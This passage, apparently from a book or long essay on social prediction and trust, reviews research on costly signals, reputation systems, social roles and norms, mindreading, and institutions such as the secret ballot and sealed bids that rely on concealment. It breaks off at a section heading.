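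Richard Sosis tested this idea on nineteenth-century American communes and found that a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was up to four times that of a religious one. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 communes imposed on their members. The more a religious commune demanded, the longer it lasted, but stricter secular communes did not last longer. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory in which any sacrifice works. It fits better with the idea that a sacrifice has to be easier for committed members than for others, but it is also possible that shared belief held the group together and strictness was just a sign of belief.

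Modern data are less favourable. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000. The survival rate was 86 per cent for religious communes and 78 per cent for the others. But the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for other features, including the commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land. Joining fees and income sharing had no significant effect either.

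This weakens the case but doesn't settle it. Missing data left only 233 communes in the main analysis, which could easily have missed a moderate effect. The directory that Bader and colleagues used also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities. And a joining fee is the same for an idler as for an enthusiast, so there is little reason to expect it to separate them. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the survival of religious communes as proof that costly signals kept them going, since some may have survived because they were bigger or older.

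### How taxi drivers choose passengers

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities have to decide within seconds whether to let a stranger sit behind them. Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill interviewed more than 100 drivers in Belfast and New York for their book *Streetwise*. They expected drivers to ignore signs a robber could easily copy, such as a smile, and to rely on ones he would find hard to fake.

The drivers' preferences broadly fit this view. Möllering (2006), in a review of the book, reports that they preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, people who phoned to people who hailed them in the street, and familiar passengers to strangers. They gave more weight to several signs together than to one alone. Local knowledge also mattered, since a sober passenger in Belfast on a Saturday night was suspicious. Looking old is not a costly signal for an old woman, but a young robber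 would struggle to imitate it, which illustrates Penn and Számadó's point.

Drivers also preferred white passengers to black ones, and in Belfast they preferred passengers of their own religion. A driver who refuses a harmless man never finds out that he was harmless, so a prejudice can survive for years without being tested. Gambetta and Hamill relied on interviews and observation, so they could describe how drivers choose but not measure how often they are right. Refusing many harmless people may still be sensible, because losing a fare is much less bad than being robbed or murdered.

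Möllering objects that the signs sort passengers imperfectly and that drivers often talk about gut feelings. He thinks real trust begins where prediction ends, with a leap of faith. But a driver who thinks a passenger is very probably safe can accept him for the money without such a leap. A bigger problem for the view that people rely on records and costly signals is that drivers also judged passengers by their manner, preferring those who seemed calm or candid to those who seemed agitated or shifty.

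### How cheats get round a record

A cheat with a bad record on eBay could try to start again by registering under a new name with a score of zero. Resnick and colleagues note that buyers therefore have to put all newcomers at some disadvantage, or sellers could easily escape a bad reputation. In their experiment, the new sellers gained up to 17 positive ratings each without visibly closing the price gap with the established seller. If a newcomer earns $1.20 less on each of his first 17 sales, a new name costs him about $20. That is enough to deter him from keeping a buyer's $15 and sending nothing, but not from doing the same with $200. Honest newcomers also have to accept these lower prices.

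Ratings may also be too generous. Sellers on eBay received negative feedback only 1 per cent of the time, and Resnick and colleagues compare leaving positive feedback to saying thank you. Even so, the rare complaints helped predict later ones. Among sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings, those with no earlier neutral or negative rating received one on 0.7 per cent of sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with exactly one.

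Buyers didn't seem to use this information. In a second experiment, with 35 pairs of lots, new sellers with one or two negative ratings sold 40 per cent of their lots and those with none sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite a later study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay displayed it prominently.

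False gossip is harder to fix. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues found in 2007 that gossip influenced players even when they could see what the other person had done, so a liar can damage someone whose actual record is available. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* states this limitation in its title. One defence is that lying about people is risky. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as an easy but risky way to punish free riders, because the target may find out who was talking. Listeners can also compare several accounts, which helps if the sources haven't just repeated one another.

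A trader making his last deal before retiring has no future business to lose, so his reputation no longer restrains him. If everyone knows when that deal will be, partners expect him to cheat in it, so he has less reason to behave in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal. In practice, people seldom know exactly when they will stop. If each sale leaves a 95 per cent chance of another, a seller can expect 19 more on average. A business can also outlive its owner. If a bakery's reputation adds £30,000 to its sale price, the baker still has £30,000 to lose in her final week. Both answers work well for shops and firms, but less well for a stranger passing through town.

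### Temptations not yet met

Even a complete and accurate record shows only how someone behaved in the situations he has been in. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020), a study of taxi detours in New York, found that drivers took detours either almost always or almost never. Passengers who could see a driver's past trips could therefore predict very well whether he would take a detour on the next one, but they couldn't tell from those trips what he would do if someone left £10,000 on the back seat.

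Suppose that out of 100 club treasurers, 5 would steal £50 if they had the chance, and another 10 would steal only if they could get £80,000. After ten years of handling small sums, the first 5 have been caught stealing. The other 95 have clean records, but 10 of them would still steal £80,000. The chance that a treasurer would steal that much is 15 per cent for the whole group and about 11 per cent for those with clean records, so ten years of honesty is much less reassuring than it sounds. Lenders have the same difficulty when someone who has always repaid small loans asks for a large one.

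Costly signals have a similar limit. A signal that takes 4 points from a cheat will deter him when being trusted is worth 3 points, but not when it is worth 10. A confidence trickster can treat the signal, or several years of honest dealing, as an investment. A club could require two signatures on every cheque instead of trying to work out what kind of man its treasurer is.

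## The view that roles, norms and incentives make people predictable

A rule that every cheque needs two signatures protects a club's money whether or not its treasurer is honest. On this view, most of social life works similarly. People predict what a cashier, a driver or a borrower will do from the position that person is in, and they seldom need to know what that person is thinking.

### What a shopper expects

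Suppose a woman buys £12 of groceries with a £20 note from a cashier she has never met. Between them, she and the shop rely on at least these predictions:

| Prediction | What makes it reasonable |
|---|---|
| The people behind her will wait their turn | A norm that most shoppers follow and resent others for breaking |
| The cashier will scan her shopping and then ask for money | The usual order of events in a shop |
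| The price will match the label | A barcode, and laws against overcharging |
| The food will be safe | Food law, and the shop's wish to keep its customers |
| She will pay before she leaves | Habit, and the risk of arrest |
| He will give her £8 change | His job, and the likelihood that she would notice and complain |
| The shop's bank will accept the £20 note | The legal and banking systems behind the currency |
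| Nobody will grab her bags on the way out | The law, and the presence of other people |

None of these predictions depends on whether the cashier is honest, bored or in love. If the customer starts patting her pockets, the cashier may guess that she is looking for her purse and wait. That guess is a small example of what philosophers call mindreading, working out someone's beliefs and desires, but the sale would probably go through without it.

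Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, makes the same argument using the example of a bank. A customer who fills in a withdrawal slip for $100 expects the teller to hand over the money because tellers usually have in the past and because that is what they are there for. She expects a cash machine to hand over money for the same reasons. She doesn't need to imagine what the teller believes and wants.

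### Conventions, scripts and norms

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained why some regularities are so dependable. A social convention, such as driving on the left, is a regularity in a group's behavior that could have been different, since driving on the right would have worked equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eating, sleeping and breathing are also regularities, but not conventions. Each driver keeps left because she expects the others to, and a driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash, so selfish and generous drivers keep left equally reliably.

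Minds still have a role in Lewis's account. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain that his conventions rest on people's knowledge and experience of one another as agents who can deliberately adjust what they do. But a driver needs to know only that people in general would rather not crash, and can rely on that without forming an opinion about the particular driver coming toward her.

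Eating in a restaurant involves dozens of actions in the right order. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed in 1977 that people remember such routines as scripts. According to Bower et al. (1979), each person learns hundreds of them, for situations such as riding a bus, visiting a dentist or asking for directions. The restaurant script has standard roles and props, so a customer expects a waiter she has never met to bring the menu before the food and the bill after it.

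Queueing differs from driving on the left because someone who pushes in usually gains by it. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow such rules anyway because they prefer to conform to a norm if they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to follow it. She and Sontuoso describe this account in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*. In the cap game, a norm could have the same effect as guilt does in Frank's theory. If breaking the norm hurt Bill as much as guilt did, he would again need to be more than two-thirds sure that Rose would give her cap. If nine people in ten in his town follow the norm, he can be that sure without looking at her face.

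People follow norms on the condition that enough others do, so norms can collapse quickly. Suppose that 95 of a shop's 100 regular customers queue, and that each would stop if fewer than 90 did. If six of them began pushing in, the other 89 would stop queuing too, though they had become no less considerate. A shopkeeper who knew their characters well might not have predicted this.

Incentives can make people predictable even where no norm does. A borrower who has secured a £60,000 loan on a £250,000 house gains little by refusing to repay, because the lender can sell the house and take the money from the proceeds. The lender doesn't have to believe that he is honest, as long as it checks that he owns the house.

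### Trusting a system instead of a person

The shop accepts the woman's £20 note because it trusts the currency, which is different from trusting her. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made this distinction in the work translated as *Trust and Power*. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, personal trust comes from familiarity and past dealings, whereas system trust is confidence in abstract systems and institutions. Luhmann thought both kinds of trust help people cope with a social world too complex and uncertain to understand fully.

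System trust lets far more people deal with one another, since nobody can get to know every customer of a supermarket. It also exposes them to different risks. A shop that accepts only cash is safe from customers who would not pay their bills, but it will lose money if the currency collapses, however honest its customers are.

### Predicting people without their beliefs

Philosophers call people's ordinary ways of making sense of each other folk psychology, and many have treated it as mainly attributing beliefs and desires. Andrews argues that people can often predict behaviour well without knowing either, and that knowing both may not be enough. Her example is Curt, who likes ten of the fifteen flavours in an ice cream shop and wants a delicious cone. Someone who knew only that would have a one in ten chance of guessing his order, but someone who knew that he chooses pistachio 80 per cent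 of the time would usually be right.

People can also predict one another from promises. If a husband says he will bring home a bottle of wine, his wife can expect the wine because people generally do what they say they will do. Andrews thinks her prediction would be no more accurate if she also attributed to him a belief that he should keep his promise and a desire to keep it.

Her own view, pluralism, is that people use many methods and often combine them. They may go by the situation, by stereotypes, by someone's character or past behaviour, or by what they would do themselves. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, almost everyone thought that a man who missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset than one who missed his by half an hour, presumably because they would feel that way themselves. In another, by Walter Mischel and colleagues, people had to predict how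 long a student would train for a track meet. They would rather know how long he had trained the week before than how hardworking his best friend thought he was.

These methods also produce errors. Andrews cites a 1931 study in which students who had cheated in an exam were more likely to expect others to cheat. In a more recent study, people imagining a negotiation with a deadline thought it would hurt them more than the other side, whether they were buying or selling. Both sides faced the same deadline, so people had the information they needed to judge its effect on the other side, but they still misjudged it.

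### How much the situation explains

If positions matter more than characters, personality should be a poor guide to what someone does on a particular occasion. Mischel concluded in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that it is, having found that measures of personality seldom correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a given situation. If half of a group would help a stranger and half wouldn't, guesses with a correlation of 0.3 would be right about 65 times in 100.

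In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson published a well-known demonstration of how strongly a situation can affect behaviour. They sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent helped, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped.

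The sample was small. Those percentages stand for 5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10, so if two more unhurried students had walked on, 63 per cent would have become 38. Knowing how hurried each student was also improves prediction only slightly. An observer who guessed that only the unhurried students would stop would have been right about 26 of the 40, compared with 24 for one who guessed that nobody would stop.

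David Funder and Daniel Ozer made a similar point in 1983. They converted the results of several famous experiments, including this one and Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, into correlations. The effects of the situation were about 0.4, only slightly above the ceiling that Mischel had found for personality. So situations and personality both predict individual acts modestly.

Character also matters more over many occasions. Suppose a measure of helpfulness correlates at 0.3 with people's behaviour on any one day, and their behaviour on one day correlates at 0.15 with their behaviour on another. The measure would then correlate at nearly 0.7 with their average behaviour over 20 days, because the effects of each day's particular circumstances would largely cancel out.

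Correlations measure how well something accounts for differences between people. In routine dealings at a shop or a bank, people behave much alike, so neither set of figures measures how predictable those dealings are. If 999 out of 1,000 bank tellers hand over the money, a personality test will help very little in predicting which ones do, but a customer who expects to get her money will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Psychologists study situations in which people behave differently from one another, so their results tend to leave out the cases that are easiest to predict.

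### People make one another predictable

Some philosophers think that people work to make each other predictable. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares ordinary life to chess. Experienced players can see what their opponents are trying to do because both have learned to think as chess requires. If an opponent moves his bishop like a knight, a player assumes that one of them has made a mistake and sorts it out with him, rather than trying to work out what private rules he is following.

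McGeer thinks people treat puzzling behaviour outside chess in much the same way. They ask for an explanation or an excuse, and if it isn't good enough, they expect the person to behave more intelligibly in future. People also regulate themselves. A man who announces that he has become a vegetarian knows his friends will comment if he orders a steak, so announcing it makes him less likely to order one.

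Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, begins with a reason to think that mindreading should be almost impossible. What someone does depends on a huge network of beliefs and desires, so any action is compatible with endless explanations. The same thing may frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it. He argues that people cope through mindshaping, which makes their minds more alike through imitation, teaching, norms and the stories they tell about themselves. An observer choosing among ten equally likely explanations will be right one time in ten. If a shared upbringing has ruled out eight of them, she will be right half the time without being any more perceptive.

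On this view, people's intentions are readable partly because people make them so. *Mindshaping*, Huebner's (2013) review of Zawidzki's book on the subject, quotes Friedrich Nietzsche's much earlier claim that breeding an animal able to make promises meant first making people uniform and predictable.

As evidence, McGeer observes that people are worse at understanding those who don't share their norms, as with autism. Researchers have often studied the trouble autistic people have in understanding others, but others have just as much trouble understanding them. This fits her theory, since neither side has learned to act in ways the other expects. But it also fits the rival theory that people simulate others by imagining themselves in the same position. People who use their own minds as a model will misread minds unlike theirs, so the mistakes should again run in both directions.

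Zawidzki thinks the main challenge, which he calls bootstrapping, is to explain how people could have shaped one another to meet their expectations if they couldn't already read minds. Part of the answer may be that much shaping requires attention only to behaviour. A father can pull his daughter back into a queue without any idea why she left it. But *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* points out that mindshaping is supposed to shape minds and not merely behaviour, and it is harder to see how someone could correct another person's reasons without some idea of what they were. Mindshaping and mindreading may well have developed together, and which came first matters little for two adults deciding whether to do business.

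### What a role leaves out

Alvin Goldman, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put mindreading at the centre of folk psychology. Goldman emphasises simulation, while Nichols and Stich combine it with general knowledge about how minds work. Defenders of this approach can object that a role helps an observer predict someone's behaviour only if the observer knows which role that person is playing. Observers can often tell this from a uniform or a place behind a counter, without thinking about beliefs. But a man working a coat hanger through a car window may be the car's owner or a thief, and the difference lies largely in what he believes and intends.

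Rules about behaviour also need exceptions. Daniel Dennett gave the example of predicting that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, and Andrews replies that it is enough to know that people duck when bricks come at them. But someone who hasn't noticed the brick won't duck. An observer can restrict the rule to people who are facing the brick, awake and not looking at their phones, but she is then tracking something very close to what they know.

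Shannon Spaulding and Evan Westra take a middle position, in which stereotypes and traits are inputs to mindreading. Spaulding accepts much of the pluralist criticism but treats it as a reason to improve theories of mindreading instead of abandoning them, according to *How We Understand Others*, a review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra, 2020) describes Westra's similar view that to call someone generous is to say something about their mind, such as that they tend to want to help.

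Successful predictions can't easily settle this dispute. *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds* discusses a stereotype that links police officers with doughnut shops. One person might only associate the two, while another might infer that officers like doughnuts. Both will expect to find an officer at the counter, so they will be right or wrong together. Their predictions would differ only if something changed what the officer wanted, such as a diet.

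New situations are a more serious problem, as pluralists largely concede. Andrews says it is hard to know whether a new colleague would run, fight or hand over her money if someone mugged her. Script theory has the same limit. CogSci Summaries explains that scripts apply only to stereotyped situations, and that other situations require a model of people's goals and plans. The philosopher Heidi Maibom suggests that a restaurant customer might need to think about a waiter's beliefs and desires only if he did something very strange, such as sitting down and eating her food.

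Even if this view is right and mindreading is rare, it could still be important. Someone might have 200 routine dealings in a week and also have to decide whether to put her savings into a partner's business. Roles would be enough to predict what people do in more than 99 per cent of these cases, but not in the one that matters most to her.

Andrews reasonably replies that mindreading may not do much better in the hard cases. Suppose Mary can't stand Fred and believes he will be at a faculty meeting. She might stay away, or she might go because she takes her job seriously or has a tenure review coming up. Someone whose plans depended on her absence would do better to ask whether she had said she wasn't coming. Similarly, a contract with the business partner could help more than another hour spent wondering what he is like.

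Contracts and roles are less helpful against people who set out to exploit them. A fraudster who phones claiming to be from a bank relies on his victim knowing how such calls normally go. The more readily people follow a familiar script, the more a thief gains by copying it. A customer can protect herself by hanging up and ringing the number on her card, so she doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounds honest. Calling back won't protect her from a real employee who abuses his position, because he does work for the bank. The bank can guard against him by requiring a second employee to approve large transfers, but only if someone there has anticipated the fraud.

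## The view that institutions need people to be partly unreadable

Some sociologists, economists and philosophers argue that people cooperate partly because they can't read each other very well, and that many institutions depend on this. A secret ballot, for example, would fail if everyone could see what others were thinking, because a landlord could see how each of his tenants had voted. Some other safeguards would still work, such as a bank's rule that a second employee must approve large transfers.

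Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, accepts that people have to know something about each other before they can deal with each other. But he says that relationships also presuppose some ignorance, and that the right mixture varies. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. If he makes the buyer his partner, he also needs to know the man's morals, temperament and daring.

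Simmel places trust between knowledge and ignorance, since people don't need to trust a partner they know everything about and can't trust one they know nothing about. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that ignorance helps. If Bill and Rose could each see that the other was bound to hand over a cap, they wouldn't need to trust each other and would still get 2 points each. Showing that institutions need concealment requires cases in which people lose something by being readable.

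Moore and Tumin (1949) argued in *Some social functions of ignorance* that ignorance can keep competition fair, but also that it preserves stereotypes and the privileges of specialists whose customers know less than they do. Ignorance can therefore sustain an arrangement without benefiting everyone in it. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that norms survive only if most breaches go unseen.

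The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended everyday reticence in his 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure". In one of his examples, an author at a party meets a man who has just published a harsh review of the author's book, and the two talk stiffly about property prices. In *Concealment And Exposure*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, D'Arcy writes that Nagel thinks people's inner lives are too unruly to put on show, and that by leaving most of what they think and feel unmentioned, people can deal with each other politely and still think freely. Nagel doesn't regard this as dishonest, because everyone knows the convention.

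A less flattering explanation is that people like privacy because it lets them escape rules they want others to obey. D'Arcy also objects that Nagel's public neutrality protects a sexist employer's contempt for the women who work for him. If that contempt affects whom he promotes, hiding it keeps the office polite but harms the women.

Much depends on who is kept from knowing. A house buyer hides her top price from her counterpart, the seller. The author and the reviewer know what they think of each other but hide their quarrel from an audience. A tenant hides his vote from an authority who could punish him for it.

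### Votes that nobody can prove

Suppose a candidate offers a voter £20 for her vote. If he can check how she voted, he can pay her afterwards. If the ballot is secret, she can take the money and vote as she likes, so her promise is worthless and he has little reason to pay for it. Secrecy also protects voters from threats, since a landlord can't evict the tenants who voted against him if he doesn't know who they are.

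The secret ballot works only if a voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. If secrecy were optional, a candidate could pay only those who proved how they had voted, and a landlord could treat any tenant who refused as an opponent. A photograph of a completed ballot brings both problems back, which is a good reason to ban such photographs.

Chile provides some of the best evidence. Until it introduced an official secret ballot in 1958, parties printed their own ballot papers, so landowners could see which ones their workers used. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in *Land and Power* (2008) that before the reform, right-wing parties, which landowners generally supported, did much better in districts where more people worked as tenant labourers on large estates. Afterwards, that difference disappeared. Other things may have changed in the countryside at the same time,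 but it is hard to see why they would have affected these districts so suddenly.

Jac Heckelman (1995) estimated that the secret ballot lowered turnout in U.S. elections for governor by about seven percentage points, presumably because some people had voted only when parties paid them. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) studied newspaper reports from rural New York and found that after the reform, parties increasingly paid their opponents' supporters to stay at home. Parties could still see who had voted, so they could check whether the people they paid had stayed away.

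Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. In surveys by Alan Gerber and colleagues (2013), about a quarter of Americans did not believe their choices were kept secret. A landlord could still frighten such a voter, even though he could not find out how she voted.

### Insurance and the value of not knowing yet

One of two farmers will end the year with 100 sacks of grain and the other with none, with equal chances for each. The first sacks matter more to each farmer than the last. A simple way to model this is to value grain at the square root of the number of sacks, so 100 sacks are worth 10 and 50 are worth 7.07.

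- If they agree in advance to share whatever grows, each is certain of 50 sacks, worth 7.07.
- If they learn who will lose before they make the agreement, the lucky farmer refuses to share. One gets 10 and the other gets 0, an average of 5.

The news was accurate and free, but it made both farmers worse off on average. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who also wrote about emotions as guarantors of promises.

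*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) begins with a related case in which news does neither good nor harm. Everyone will harvest 200 units of corn in one kind of weather and 80 in the other, and nobody can change this. Telling everyone next year's weather changes prices but not how much anyone eats. But someone who alone knows the weather can profit by selling his claims to corn in the weather that won't occur and buying more claims to corn in the weather that will. People may therefore spend a lot to discover things that are worthless to the community as a whole.

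The result changes when people can act on the news. Hirshleifer next supposes that each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow two and a half more in one kind of weather, but has to choose which kind. A public forecast then lets everybody choose correctly. For the two farmers, a warning would be worth having, even if it destroyed the insurance, if it let the unlucky one save at least about 17 sacks of his crop. They would do better still if they agreed to share before hearing the warning.

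Insurance therefore requires that neither party know the outcome when they make the agreement. If one farmer secretly knew it, she would agree to share only when she was going to lose, so the other should refuse her offer. Health insurance would have the same problem if people could hide what they knew about their own health from insurers. This mutual ignorance is different from one farmer being unreadable to the other.

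### Sealed bids and bargaining

Concealment in bargaining often just moves money from one person to another. Suppose a seller would accept £200 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay £300. If the seller can read the buyer's limit and refuse to haggle, he can charge her £299, and if she can read his, she can offer £201. Either way the bicycle is sold, and together they gain £100.

Being unreadable matters more when someone has to invest first. Suppose a café owner could spend £10,000 on a kitchen that would raise her profits by £15,000. If her landlord can see the extra profit and raise the rent by the whole £15,000, she will lose £10,000, so she won't build the kitchen. If he can't see the profit, she will build it and keep £5,000. Her being unreadable to him makes the investment possible, but a ten-year lease at a fixed rent would too, without hiding anything.

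Sealed bids keep rivals from reading one another. In an open auction, members of a price-fixing ring can see at once if one of them breaks their agreement, and punish him. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that governments help such rings when they open sealed bids in public and announce who bid what. Denmark's competition authority accidentally tested the effect of such openness in 1993, when it began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that customers would shop around. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and concluded that publication had probably helped the firms to stop undercutting each other. One market is limited evidence, but the case shows how making competitors readable to each other can harm their customers.

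The strongest opposing result comes from Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983). They proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a sale isn't certain to be worthwhile, no voluntary way of bargaining can secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to exaggerate, and sometimes both exaggerate so much that they fail to agree.

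They also calculated the loss in a simple case, where each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100. Under the best possible arrangement, a sale takes place only if the buyer values the object at least £25 more than the seller does. This prevents 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the least to gain, so the buyer and seller lose only about 16 per cent of the total gains from trade. If they could read each other's valuations, they would have no reason to lose any. In bargaining, then, with the café as an exception, being unreadable mostly protects one party's share while shrinking the total.

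### When a right to silence doesn't help

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why letting people keep quiet about something can fail to keep it private when people can prove what they say.

In a simple example, ten job candidates have different test scores, from 1 to 10, and each can show the employer a certificate or say nothing. If all ten say nothing, the employer will assume an average score of 5.5, so everyone with 6 or more does better by showing the certificate. The employer now knows that the silent candidates have scores from 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with 4 and 5 show theirs. That leaves an average of 2, so the candidate with 3 shows the certificate, followed by the one with 2. Only the candidate with 1 stays silent, and the employer can infer that score from the silence. Economists call this unravelling. The other candidates' choices expose the weakest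 ones, even though nobody has forced them to reveal anything.

Unravelling stops early if silence can have an innocent explanation. Suppose ten more candidates of the same average ability never took the test and can't prove that they didn't. Silent candidates now average about 4.6, so those with scores of 1 to 4 can hide among the untested. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case in 1985. Unravelling also stops early if audiences don't think through what silence implies. In experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, receivers were not suspicious enough of people who kept quiet, so people with bad news gained by withholding it. Similarly, Alan Mathios (2000) found that most of the fattier salad dressings in American supermarkets had no nutrition labels before these became compulsory, and that the fattiest lost sales afterwards.

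So in practice a right to conceal gives some protection, but less as proof becomes cheaper and audiences become more sceptical. This would also apply to AI agents if they could prove facts about themselves. Where an institution really depends on concealment, it needs a rule or a technology that makes revealing impossible, or makes it useless:

| Arrangement | Who must not know | Would a right to stay silent be enough? |
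|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Vote buyers, landlords, the government | No. Loyal voters would prove their votes and expose the rest |
| Insurance against a loss that a test can predict | Both parties, until they have signed | No. People with good results would show them |
| Sealed bids | Rival bidders | No. A ring could require its members to prove what they bid |
| Haggling over a price | The other party | Only if buyers can't prove how little they can pay |

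Since 2008, for example, American law has barred health insurers from using genetic test results to set premiums. If the law had only let applicants keep their results private, anyone who did so would have looked like a bad risk.

### Hints that both sides understand

A driver stopped for speeding might hold a banknote next to his licence and say to the police officer, "I'm sure we can sort this out here." Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee explain in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008) why he doesn't offer a bribe openly. Suppose the bribe is £50, the fine is £200, and an arrest for bribery would cost him £5,000.

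- If he says nothing, he pays £200.
- If he offers the bribe openly, he pays £50 to a corrupt officer but loses £5,000 if the officer is honest. He should do this only if he is at least 97 per cent sure that the officer is corrupt.
- If he hints, a corrupt officer takes the £50. An honest one can't prove anything and fines him £200.

For the driver, hinting at a bribe is never worse than silence, and usually much better than offering one openly. The hint protects him even if an honest officer understands it perfectly, as long as a court would have doubts. The officer can read the driver's intention quite well, but the hint doesn't give a court proof of it.

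Most hints carry no risk of arrest, such as when a man invites a colleague up for coffee after dinner. Both may know what the invitation means, and they can still go on as friends if she declines. In his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, Pinker develops an explanation based on common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. After a hint, she may wonder whether he realises that she understood, and he may wonder whether she thinks he has noticed her refusal. A blunt proposition removes those doubts, which makes it hard for either of them to act as if nothing had been said.

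The same idea explains why Nagel's author and reviewer can chat about houses only while neither mentions the review. But it gives limited support to the view that people need to be unreadable, because both pairs read each other well. They need some uncertainty about what the other has noticed, or at least permission to ignore it.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Popitz argued that people keep following a norm partly because they don't see how often others break it. A shop's regular customers, for example, may queue only as long as they think nearly everyone else does. If six of them push in but the rest notice only two, the rest keep queuing. Opp, in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, quotes Popitz's conclusion that a society which uncovered every deviation would ruin the validity of its own norms. Popitz also thought that ignorance spares a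 society the work of punishing everyone who breaks them.

*Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) tested part of this with 466 people. Each threw a die in private and was paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could tell who had lied, but the researchers could estimate how many had, because honest reports would contain about equal numbers of each face. Before a second throw, they told some participants about other people's lying, and this group then lied more than those told nothing. Since nobody risked punishment, the news can't have worked by making punishment seem less likely. In a follow-up experiment, the effect depended on participants' earlier beliefs about how common lying was.

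The experiment supports Popitz on imitation, but the stakes were small and nobody suffered visibly from the lies. Opp doubts that the argument holds for every norm. He thinks more people in a city would dodge fares if they learned that fare dodging was much more common than they had supposed. But he thinks the norm against child abuse grew stronger when the public learned how many clergy had abused children, and that the earlier ignorance had only harmed the victims. He suggests the effect depends on how much harm people think the norm prevents. These are his judgements about two examples, not measurements, but they are plausible. They imply that the argument is weakest for the crimes people most want to stop.

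### Watching people work

Managers often assume that people work better when others can see them. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that could make two million mobile devices a week. Its managers had designed it so they could see across floors several football fields long, and workers wore hats whose colours showed their jobs. Three Chinese-born students worked on the production lines without the other workers knowing they were researchers. During their breaks, they recorded what they had seen, producing notes on about 800 hours of work in the first month.

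Researchers found that workers put effort into hiding things from managers, including better ways of doing their jobs. Earlier studies had found similar behaviour. Bernstein describes managers who were ordered to carry out surprise inspections but telephoned ahead with the time and route. In both cases, the people in charge knew less even though they could observe more.

Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which the factory hung curtains around four production lines. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent compared with the others. The curtains hid the workers' methods from people outside the group, but the workers could still see each other, and the factory still counted what each line produced. Bernstein thinks privacy let the workers try things out, solve problems together and avoid distraction. However, the experiment covered only four lines, and their output was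 easy to count. In a department whose results take years to appear, the same privacy could just as easily hide idleness.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat explained why the difference between methods and results matters. Suppose the right decision on interest rates is to hold them steady 70 per cent of the time and to change them the rest of the time. Half of all advisers always read the economy correctly, while the other half are right only 60 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which kind an adviser is, including the adviser.

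If advisers say what they think, able ones recommend holding rates 70 per cent of the time and mediocre ones only 54 per cent. An adviser who recommends a change therefore has a 61 per cent chance of being mediocre. If his employer judges him by his advice, he can protect himself by always recommending no change, and he will be right 70 per cent of the time. If she sees only whether his advice worked, he does best to say what he thinks. Advisers are then right 80 per cent of the time, so she gets better advice when she can't see what they recommend.

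The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings, but most members did not know that the staff kept transcripts. They found out in 1993, and the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software that sorts speech into topics to compare the committee's newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers had more need to build a reputation. After 1993, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. They also took less part in the back-and-forth over policy. Because newcomers had more influence overall on what others went on to discuss, Hansen and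 colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. But more influence doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and we can't observe what the committee would have decided in the 1990s if the transcripts had stayed secret. The evidence shows that an audience changes what people say, but doesn't establish that the committee should have met unobserved.

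### Opinions that people hide

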